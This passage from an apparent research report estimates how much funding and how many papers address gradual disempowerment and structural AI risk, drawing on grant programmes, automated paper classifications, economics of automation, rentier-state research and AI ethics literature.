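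The institute wanted work on AI as it might develop over the next two to five years, and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer. That limit is sensible for a small programme that wants usable results, but it disadvantages research on gradual disempowerment, which mostly looks further ahead.

The AI Security Institute's list of funded projects includes a study at Ulster University of AI agents in judicial decisions and one at Glasgow and Edinburgh of the social vulnerabilities that smart wearables expose. Three others cover AI in hazardous workplaces, confidential computing and trustworthy AI agents. The Ulster project is the most relevant to human influence, since courts are one of the places where a state still depends on people's judgement. Judging by their titles, at least two of the five projects belong in the broad count, and none is clearly about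 a permanent loss of influence.

The same institute's first round of alignment grants, to projects in eight countries, totalled £27 million, nearly seven times the value of the first phase on systemic safety (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI committed $7.5 million of this, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Counting the full £27 million as government spending and then adding the companies' contributions would count those contributions twice.

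The US government shows a similar preference in AI Forge, a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It funds university work on interpreting and controlling AI, and on making it robust and reliable. Manifund puts a typical award at about $1.5 million over one year, more than five times the largest grant in the UK's systemic programme.

AI Forge is a poor guide to what research councils spend on AI and society, because its purpose is technical. The National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Union's research programmes also fund economics, political science and law, and grants in these fields may cover AI without having it in the title. A broad count based only on dedicated AI programmes would miss these grants and could be far too low.

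### Company grants and staff

OpenAI also funds outside research directly. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, an average of about $71,000 in cash each, for six months' work. Six of them clearly study how AI may change work, incomes or public finances:

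- the American Enterprise Institute and Urban Institute, on low, moderate and severe disruption of jobs
- the Centre for European Policy Studies, on who receives the gains from AI in Europe
- the European Centre for International Political Economy, on wider ownership of productive assets
- the Progressive Policy Institute, on benefits that people keep when they change jobs
- the Tax Foundation, on tax revenue as AI changes wages and profits
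- the Windfall Trust, on national policies for different AI scenarios

If all 14 projects received equal shares, these six would get about $430,000 in cash, or $860,000 with credits at face value. The ownership and tax projects relate to two of the ties Kulveit and colleagues discuss: people's need for wages and governments' need for taxpayers. But the projects' stated aim is to design economic policy, and neither description mentions a lasting loss of influence.

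Several of the others use AI as a tool. A Korean project, for example, uses it to assess how well the National Assembly oversees the government. Another project develops warning signs that AI systems are improving themselves without control, which is closer to work on misalignment.

Credits and computing power are hard to compare with cash. Nvidia has promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That comes to $50 million a year at Nvidia's valuation, but researchers can't pay salaries with it, and it may cost Nvidia less than that to provide.

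Most of what companies spend on safety or social research probably never appears as a grant. Anthropic, for example, has staff who study AI's effects on society and the economy, and their salaries are ordinary company costs. So are the salaries of alignment researchers. Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing substantial resources in model safety, but he gives no figure.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of how large the omission could be. Earlier counts put technical safety staff at AI companies at 90 to more than 500. If each costs $500,000 a year, excluding computing power, companies spend between $45 million and $250 million on alignment. The earlier estimate of philanthropic spending on alignment in 2025 was $70–351 million, so including companies might add a modest amount to the total or more than double it.

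Leaving companies out can therefore distort the comparison in either direction. For example, if funders give $200 million to alignment and $100 million to research in the broad count, the ratio is 2 to 1. If companies also spend $150 million of their own on alignment and $20 million on social and economic research, the full ratio is 2.9 to 1. Adding only the companies' social and economic research to the funders' totals, perhaps because reports on it are easier to find, would give 1.7 to 1.

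### The effect on the broad and narrow counts

The table below converts the main commitments to yearly amounts, assuming that the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme lasts five years and the UK's first phase lasts one. The low figures include only awarded grants that look like research from their titles or descriptions. The high figures include the full pledges and an equal share of the resilience programme for research on young people.

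| Source | Yearly amount | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $100m pledged | $2–100m | $0 |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic programme | $50m pledged | $0–50m | $0 so far |
| OpenAI Foundation, research on young people | about $33m, if a quarter of the grants | $0–33m | $0 |
| OpenAI, six economic projects | $0.4m, or $0.9m with credits | $0.4–0.9m | $0 |
| UK systemic safety, first phase | up to $5.4m | $2.2–5.4m | $0 |
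| **Total** | | **$5–189m** | **$0 so far** |

Including the $2–100 million that AI safety funders may spend on the middle count in 2026, the broad count is about $7–289 million. The top of that range is above $230 million, the lowest estimate of philanthropic spending on alignment, but spending would be that high only if every pledge became research. In the table, announced awards from Humanity AI's shared fund, the UK programme and OpenAI total at most about $14 million.

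The true broad count could be higher than the table shows, because the table has no figures for general research council grants or companies' own social scientists. Including them would barely change the narrow count unless some of those researchers already explicitly study gradual disempowerment.

The OpenAI Foundation's economic programme is the most likely to change these counts. If a third of its yearly $50 million went to long-term economic security, and a tenth of that paid for research on how people keep their influence, the narrow count would grow by about $1.7 million a year. That is less than 1% of the broad count's upper estimate, but the narrow count may now be as low as $0.3 million, so it could grow several times over.

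## How many papers study structural risk?

None of the main counts of AI research papers has a category for structural risk. The largest recent one covers 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, including 6,408 about AI safety or AI ethics. Regrouping its categories gives 46 papers that roughly match the middle count, or 376 after adding research on several of AI's effects on society. Both numbers leave out most research in economics, law and political science. Surveys that count mentions of risks suggest much more interest, because far more documents mention concentrated power than study it.

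### How the largest count works

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro examined whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. They classified the main-track papers from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The ethics conferences supplied only 2.5% of the papers. They found that none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

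The classification had two stages. In the first, a language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- **AI safety** = aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk
- **AI ethics** = harms that AI systems cause to people and groups
- **Reliability and explainability** = robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models
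- **General machine learning** = everything else

Silva and Oduro told the model to choose safety or ethics in uncertain cases, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. The model kept 8,374 papers, or 12% of the total.

In the second stage, Silva and Oduro ran a variant of the same model on those papers with a longer set of instructions. The model scored how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal, and assigned each paper a main subdomain, such as privacy or interpretability. Silva and Oduro dropped every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

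The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025. Three subdomains make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training.

These totals depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, who also counted work on robustness and explainability as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage classed only 27% as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

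### Agreement and kappa

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model from a different family repeat both stages on samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study. The 85% figure is weaker evidence of reliable labels than it seems.

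Two raters who give most items the same label will often agree by chance. Suppose two models each pass 90% of papers at random. Both will pass 81% of the papers and both will reject 1%, so they will agree on 82% without having read anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

Here A is the share of items on which the raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. κ is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

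For the centrality score, κ was only 0.46, which researchers usually call moderate. With A at 0.85, this implies that C was about 0.72. The models could therefore have exceeded chance agreement by at most 0.28, and they exceeded it by 0.13. C was high because both models passed most of the papers. The study's own model passed 77%, and these figures imply that the second would have passed about 90%. Using the second model's labels would therefore have added at least a thousand papers to the 6,408.

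The lower total is probably closer to what Silva and Oduro intended by their definitions. One of them read the titles and abstracts of the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about centrality, and agreed with the study's model on 29. Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that is more stable than κ when one label dominates, was 0.79. But one person's review can't show whether others would apply the definitions the same way, and nobody checked for papers that both models misread.

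The models also agreed on a paper's group of subdomains 85% of the time. Here κ was 0.83, because there were many groups and so chance agreement was low. This is reassuring for large groups such as interpretability, but less so for small subdomains, because the check can't detect a paper placed in the wrong subdomain of the right group. For example, multi-agent safety, with 19 papers, shares a group with scalable oversight, which has 113 papers on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. If the model had mistakenly put six multi-agent papers under scalable oversight, the true multi-agent count would be almost a third higher.

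### Regrouping the categories

Silva and Oduro's 39 subdomains do not include structural risk, and this is partly deliberate. They took their definition of safety from the frameworks that AI companies use to decide which risks require action, and they note that it is narrower than the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which includes systemic risks.

Regrouping the subdomains can still give a rough idea of how much structural work the conferences publish. The smaller selection below contains the three safety subdomains closest to the middle count. The larger one adds five ethics subdomains on work, politics, culture or institutions, which brings it closer to the broad count.

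| Subdomain | Papers | Running total | Share of 6,408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | 21 | 21 | 0.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 40 | 0.6% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | **46** | **0.7%** |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | 233 | 3.6% |
| Labour and data work | 58 | 291 | 4.5% |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 | 324 | 5.1% |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 | 351 | 5.5% |
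| Public-sector AI | 25 | **376** | **5.9%** |

The true number of structural papers could be higher than either 46 or 376. Some are probably in subdomains outside both selections, such as regulation and standards (140 papers) or normative and philosophical foundations (313). Others may not have reached the second stage. For example, a paper on how self-interested agents learn to cooperate could be directly relevant to interacting AI agents, but if its abstract doesn't mention safety, the model would probably have classed it as general machine learning.

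The numbers aren't lower bounds either, because many of the papers they include may have little to do with structural risk. A paper under policy and governance might propose a better way to audit a single model. One under misinformation might describe a more accurate fake news detector, and one under environmental impact might measure how much electricity a model uses.

The larger selection is especially sensitive to which subdomains it includes, and two defensible choices give totals that differ more than fourfold. About half of its papers come from misinformation and public discourse, and removing them lowers the total to 189, or 2.9% of the confirmed papers. Adding regulation and philosophical foundations to the full selection raises the total to 829, or 12.9%.

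The narrow count is harder to extract. If the model classed a paper on gradual disempowerment as safety, it would probably put the paper under policy and governance or strategy and forecasting. Those two subdomains have 27 papers in total, so probably fewer than 27 of the safety papers belong in the narrow count. The ethics papers could include more.

A LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, gives somewhat higher figures. It finds 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 papers from three machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Of those safety papers, 79 (3.4%) are in the same three subdomains, compared with 2.1% of Silva and Oduro's. Multi-agent safety accounts for most of the difference, with 45 papers to Silva and Oduro's 19. Interest in multi-agent safety may have grown, since about 43% of the post's safety papers date from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro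 left out. Small differences in the instructions could also explain the difference. The post used nearly the same categories and a model from the same family, so it is not an independent check on the low share.

### Comparison with neighbouring fields

The same subdomains can give rough totals for technical alignment and misuse. In the table below, alignment covers all the safety papers on understanding, training, supervising or controlling models, and theoretical work on agents. Misuse covers the papers on attacks, safeguards, dangerous capabilities and biological risk.

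| Area | Papers | Share of 6,408 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | 4,226 | 65.9% |
| Technical alignment | 1,346 | 21.0% |
| Misuse | 685 | 10.7% |
| Structural risk, smaller selection | 46 | 0.7% |
| Other safety papers | 105 | 1.6% |

As in the staff counts, the boundary between alignment and misuse is uncertain, mainly because red-teaming (422 papers) is relevant to both. Together, the two areas have about 44 times as many papers as the smaller structural selection. This ratio is near the top of the earlier range for staff, where technical safety was 13 to 46 times the middle count.

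The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the staff and paper counts cover largely different people. The staff estimates came from organisations that work on AI safety, but most safety papers at these conferences come from researchers whom a count of those organisations would leave out. According to the LessWrong post, only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a verified connection to a safety organisation or funder on its list. An estimated 10% of such connections were missed, too few to change the result much.

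A low count of papers at these conferences is also not enough to show that few people work on a subject. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on AI control, although Redwood Research, one of the larger recipients of alignment funding in 2026, specialises in it. Four familiar concerns in AI safety (control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk) have only 28 papers between them, fewer than the smaller structural selection.

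The choice of conferences also matters. Nearly half of the ethics papers at two of the large machine learning conferences are about privacy, while the papers at two of the ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which are closer to structural risk. A sample with more ethics conferences might well contain a larger share of structural work.

### Wider definitions of AI safety

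Other counts include far more safety research, but not more that is recognisably structural. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Georgetown research centre CSET, trained a model to find safety articles in a collection of hundreds of millions of academic publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, or around 2% of all AI research. That is roughly 20 times as many as Silva and Oduro found.

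ETO's total is much larger because it covers many more publications and uses what ETO calls a very broad definition. The prominent clusters in ETO's earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). Silva and Oduro would put much of this under ethics or reliability. ETO also warns that its model sometimes mislabels articles as safety research.

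The total has since grown. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The page breaks the total down by country and institution but not by type of risk, so it doesn't show whether structural research has grown at the same rate.

Dividing a category count from one source by a total from another would be a mistake. The 46 papers in the smaller structural selection are 2.1% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers but would be only 0.1% of ETO's 45,000 articles. Structural risk would then look about 20 times more neglected, only because ETO searched more publications and used a wider definition of safety.

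A literature review can describe the subjects of papers in more detail than an automated count, though for fewer papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show that AI safety is about much more than existential risk. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk, from most to least common:

1. noise and outliers in data
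2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification
4. lack of control enforcement
5. unsafe exploration, in which a system does damage while learning by trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, in which the data change over time
8. undesirable behaviour

All eight describe what can go wrong with an AI system or its development. Some of the papers touch on wider concerns. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention under lack of monitoring that opaque systems may diminish human agency, and under control enforcement they include the safety of a system in the context where people use it. But they have no separate category for competition, institutions or the distribution of power.

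The review's method makes that result likely. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then excluded papers that weren't motivated by a clear need for safe AI algorithms. An economist writing about labour's share of income would probably use none of those words and have no algorithm in mind. The search also closed in November 2023, more than a year before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The review is good evidence that older peer-reviewed safety research concentrated on individual systems, but it provides little evidence about whether other disciplines studied structural risk.

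### Mentioning a risk and studying it

Structural risk looks much less neglected in the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The latest version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, sorted into 24 subdomains. The table below gives the share of documents that mention each subdomain and the share of all risks that fall into it. The last three rows cover discrimination, misuse and misalignment, for comparison.

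| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality and declining job quality | 44% | 4% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
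| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% |

By this measure, power centralisation gets nearly as much attention as misaligned AI, with 41% of documents against 49%. Among the conference papers, those on technical alignment outnumbered the smaller structural selection by about 29 to 1.

The two measures differ so much because mentioning a risk takes much less work than studying it. A document that lists 20 dangers of AI and gives concentrated power a single sentence counts towards the 41% just as a long analysis would. Studying the risk could mean collecting data on who controls computing power, modelling how a lead in AI turns into political influence, or testing a safeguard.

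The table shows that more documents mention competitive dynamics than multi-agent risks, but those that mention multi-agent risks divide the subject much more finely. Competitive dynamics appears in about 15 documents but accounts for only 1% of the risks, or about one entry per document. Multi-agent risks account for 3% and come from just five documents, which average roughly ten entries each. One of the five, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, covers no other subdomain.

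The repository's selection rules widen the gap between the number of documents that mention structural risk and the number that study it. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk. A paper entirely about gradual disempowerment would normally be ineligible, while a general list with one line about human autonomy could qualify. These rules suit a repository meant for comparing classifications, but they make it unsuitable for counting specialised research.

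The subdomains also include much that isn't structural risk. Power centralisation covers unequal access to AI because of language or cost. Loss of human agency covers people who rely on AI to choose meals or a career, as well as organisations that hand decisions to AI to stay competitive. Of these examples, only the one about organisations closely resembles gradual disempowerment.

A related project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk subdomain* analysis, found much less attention to concentrated power in official documents. It used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents covered the same 24 subdomains. Power centralisation, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, and multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents. Security, privacy and transparency were among the most often covered. Most of the documents are US government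 proposals, and many are federal, so the results may not reflect other countries' priorities. The project also found that the model tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance language.

These two sets of documents suggest that people who list AI risks know about concentrated power and competition, but that American policymakers have written comparatively little about them. Neither set shows how much research exists, so a funder would still need to count studies to know whether the subject is neglected.

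### What conference counts miss

Much of the research in the broad count would never appear at an AI conference. Economists usually publish in journals and as working papers, legal scholars in law reviews, and political scientists in journals and books. A study of how ChatGPT affected freelance writers' earnings could therefore be well known among economists but absent from all ten of Silva and Oduro's conferences.

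The missing work could easily change the comparison with technical alignment. The larger structural selection has 376 papers and alignment has 1,346, a gap of about 160 papers a year over six years. Researchers in economics, law and political science might well publish that many together on how AI affects work, politics and institutions. If so, including their papers would bring the broad count up to or above the conference total for alignment, though the narrow count might hardly change.

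Adding economics journals to the structural count without also broadening the alignment count would exaggerate the amount of structural work, because many alignment papers also appear elsewhere. The LessWrong post warns that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of AI safety research. A fair count would include every kind of publication that each field normally uses.

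The narrow count probably misses mainly preprints, reports and forum posts, because the few people who work directly on gradual disempowerment often publish that way. By the earlier head count, they amount to 2–10 full-time equivalents. If each produced two papers or reports a year, the total would be 4–20 a year. A complete list would therefore be short, but a count that left out informal publications could miss most of it.

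ETO, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, drew on collections that extend beyond computer science, but both looked for work on AI safety. They may have missed papers that don't use that phrase, such as a political scientist's on automated bureaucracy or a lawyer's on the delegation of public authority. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and the AI Risk Repository includes only documents in English.

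A publication count also gives a book that took five years the same weight as a forum post that took an afternoon. One project may appear as a post, then a working paper, then a journal article, and would count three times unless someone matched the versions. Leaving out working papers would avoid some of this duplication, but it would remove the newest economics research, because journals can take years to publish a paper. A study of AI's effects on wages that began in 2023 might still not have appeared in a journal by the end of 2025, when Silva and Oduro's data stop.

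## Do established fields already study the same problems under other names?

Economists, political scientists and legal scholars were studying parts of the gradual disempowerment argument long before it had that name. Kulveit and colleagues cite economists on automation and decades of research on oil-rich states. If these fields have already done most of the research, a narrow count of 2–10 FTEs mainly reflects how few people use the new term.

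The objection is strong for most individual steps of the argument. But the argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, several institutions failing together, and the loss of influence being permanent. Older fields cover these three conditions much less evenly.

### Automation and labour's share of income

Economists have a detailed theory of what happens when machines take over people's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by capital such as machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which they call displacement. New kinds of work, such as programming, give tasks back to people, which they call reinstatement. Automation also raises productivity, which can increase demand for workers in the remaining tasks. It can therefore raise or lower wages, but it always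 reduces labour's share of an industry's output.

In the simplest version of the model, the tasks in use run from N − 1 to N, so the range always has a length of 1. Capital does every task up to I, and people do the rest:

labour's share = N − I

If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers receive 60% of output. Automation that raises I to 0.5 cuts their share to 50%, and new tasks that raise N to 1.1 bring it back to 60%.

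Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the two effects in the United States from changes in each industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital could not explain. They attributed falls to displacement and rises to reinstatement.

| Yearly effect on demand for labour | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| **Net effect** | **−0.01%** | **−0.35%** |

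The estimates assume that markets are competitive and that an industry doesn't automate and create new tasks at the same time. But they fit other evidence, since industries with more robots or routine jobs shifted away from labour, and those with more new job titles shifted towards it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the long stability of labour's share. According to these results, that stability depended after the war on two large effects that happened to cancel out, but they have not done so since 1987.

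This model assumes that people keep an advantage in the newest tasks, so it can't describe near-total replacement. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

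Wages do not fall to zero in this model, because a worker is still worth the computing power it would take to replace them. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to, total output could not rise, because in a competitive economy everyone already works where they add most. The group must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as it could produce inside.

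The proof covers workers as a whole, so particular groups could still lose badly. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed land, it would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo thinks this would do limited damage, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz were less confident in 2018. Kulveit and colleagues recount that the two considered whether competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable, which is close to absolute disempowerment.

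Economists also disagree about whether labour's share would reach zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that it stays positive if machines can never do some essential physical task. If physical work accounted for 30% of the value of output in that model, workers would keep 30% of income indefinitely. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find that a falling labour share has usually been good for wages. They attribute to it 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, but still expect the shift to cause serious social and political problems.

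Economists study the near-total replacement of human workers, and some of their results count against the more alarming versions of the argument. They say much less about who would hold power afterwards. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource, but his model doesn't include a government that could refuse to do either.

### States that need their citizens less

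Political scientists have studied governments in roughly that position, called rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to show how a government can become less responsive: people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal.

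Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that there are many hundreds of books and articles on the harmful effects of resource wealth. A 2001 study by Michael Ross, one of these works, has almost 4,000 citations. For comparison, only 46 of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified were in the subdomains closest to the middle count.

According to Brookings' *Book Review* of Ross's *The Oil Curse*, oil-rich countries are 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. Before 1980, however, oil-rich developing countries were about as likely to be authoritarian as oil-poor ones. Oil income alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce autocracy, and anyone using oil to predict the effects of AI income would need to know what changed.

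*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison directly and concludes that governments should pass laws to tax AI now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. It also claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe because both governments spend heavily on public jobs and services. Their citizens' situation is closer to relative disempowerment.

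An oil state can do without much income tax, but it still needs police, soldiers and officials, whom AI could also replace. The record of oil states might therefore understate the danger from AI, and it can't show what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

Research on how countries become democratic raises a similar question. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain voting rights as a concession to people who could otherwise revolt. A frightened elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor have no reason to believe the promise will outlast the threat. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible. The book supports this with historical cases, including the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain.

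Their theory implies that elites would have less reason to make concessions, or to honour earlier ones, if AI let governments put down any revolt with automated forces or stop most people from organising one. But the theory is about a struggle between groups of people in which one group always ends up in charge, so it doesn't cover the version of gradual disempowerment in which elites lose control too.

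Research on coups has the same limit. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the armed forces that the coup will work. This explains why soldiers' cooperation matters and is useful to anyone trying to prevent an AI-enabled coup, but it can't show how often coups would succeed if the plotters' forces needed no convincing.

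### Companies, surveillance and reliance on machines

Some legal scholarship comes closer to structural risk. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI is transforming all states, including democratic ones, in ways that bypass control by law, politics and citizens. It rejects the common view that the danger is AI falling into the wrong hands. Its examples include surveillance and the spread of companies such as Palantir into government departments for health, tax and defence. The argument nearly matches the cause test for structural risk, since replacing the officials or the company would not remove the problem.

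*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI with oil for a different reason. Companies now sell governments "sovereign AI", which is supposed to give a country control over its own technology. The paper argues that by asserting control over the technology, these companies challenge the state's authority. Both works would belong in the middle count because they discuss concentrated power, although neither has "power concentration" or "disempowerment" in its title. But they mostly describe power moving from governments to companies, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also worry about power passing from people to AI systems, including inside the companies that seem to be winning.

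The study of over-reliance on machines is older still. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who only supervise a machine lose the skills they will need when it fails. The clinicians mentioned earlier, who became worse at detecting tumours, fit that pattern. Researchers can test such effects in experiments, so the evidence for them is better than for most other steps of the argument.

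But these experiments usually involve one person and one system. The usual remedies, such as training or a better interface, assume the employer wants to keep the person. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish companies that insist on close human oversight. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, before it does. Studying these effects requires combining research on supervision with research on markets and education.

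### Failures that spread and last

Combining results from different fields can change what they imply. An economist may show that a country could easily afford to replace lost wages with state payments. A political scientist may show that governments become less accountable when they don't depend on their citizens for money. If both are right, the remedy for lost wages makes governments less accountable. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, with the state gaining economic leverage over people as they lose theirs over it.

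They give a similar example from culture. A government could regulate AI content to protect people from manipulation, but this would give it more power over what its citizens hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would guard against that, but it would also expose the government to AI's influence on public opinion.

Older fields have studied some of these links. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes, and research on lobbying covers many such cases. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition can force states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. But nobody seems to have estimated how strong these links would be once AI did most of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't provide an estimate either, since it argues from historical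 examples.

The claim that the loss would be permanent is even harder to find in older research, mainly because history has few examples. Rulers who ignored their people's needs still depended on those people, and their regimes could collapse. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, suggests one way a loss of influence might become hard to reverse. As the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, the immediate harm from holding it back becomes larger and easier to see. People may also grow attached to AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs.

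*The Closing Window* also gives reasons this might not happen. Job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI, and a government could make restraint politically easier by letting people keep using existing systems. A reversal becomes less likely as it gets politically harder, but that is far from showing it would be impossible.

### Does AI ethics fill the gap?

AI ethics is the most obvious place to look for research that connects these subjects, because it is about AI and draws on several disciplines. An early paper, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019), found little such research there. It argued that the field concentrated on better design and on holding particular people or companies responsible, and largely neglected harms that nobody in particular had caused. When ethics papers did mention such risks, they usually meant warfare or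 a race between AI developers.

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues use the example of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the company used personal data from Facebook to target political messages. Regulators and the public focused on the illegal sharing of the data, so other campaigns could keep using AI to target voters as long as they obtained their data legally.

Their main illustration is an imaginary AI system that predicts harvests. It forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields in a region that grows 10% of the world's supply, which would reduce the global harvest by only 2%. But growers hoard maize, prices jump, and a powerful country considers seizing a neighbour's farmland. The system works correctly and nobody misuses it. This is clearly a structural risk, though it has little to do with losing human influence over institutions.

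The 2019 paper based its claim on a reading of the literature rather than a count, and AI ethics has grown a great deal since. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from an earlier review and the websites of 35 research groups and companies. One of them read every title and abstract in random order and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed. The table shows the most common ethics label and the labels closest to structural risk.

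| Risk | Field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
| Erosion of civic discourse and social justice | Ethics | 127 |
| Erosion of shared knowledge | Ethics | 85 |
| Corporate capture of governance and regulation | Ethics | 75 |
| Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | Ethics | 22 |
| Job displacement, mass unemployment and unequal wages | Ethics | 15 |
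| Deskilling and over-automation | Ethics | 9 |
| Accumulative systemic risks | Safety | 114 |
| Conflicting goals among AI agents | Safety | 66 |
| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | Safety | 20 |

Nearly half of the ethics papers concern biased decisions. The counts for the six ethics labels below that one add up to 333, but a paper can have several labels, so they cover between 127 and 333 papers, or 7–19% of the total. The three labels on workers, jobs and skills cover at most 46 papers, which is surprisingly few.

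The 114 safety papers on accumulative systemic risks are also more than one might expect from the earlier counts. That category includes an idea Kasirzadeh herself proposed in 2024, that many smaller harms could weaken society until it collapses. Someone less familiar with the idea might have applied the label less often, and nobody repeated the labelling to check.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry about weak governance and a lack of transparency, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want governance to establish who is liable when a system harms someone, while safety researchers more often want it to keep systems reliable. On labour, ethics researchers study current and near-term conditions in much more detail, while safety researchers are more interested in what the world would look like after AGI. A researcher interested in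 gradual disempowerment would need to connect the two.

They list this connection among their open questions, asking whether a single framework could treat today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control as points on a continuum of unequal power and lost human agency. Their selection of papers may have missed some attempts to build such a framework. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, and they took ethics papers from only two conferences, so most law and philosophy journals are missing.

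### What separate groups of authors can show

Ethics and safety researchers might also be duplicating each other's work without knowing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields don't engage with each other, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts. In that case, adding up both fields' spending would overstate the progress made.

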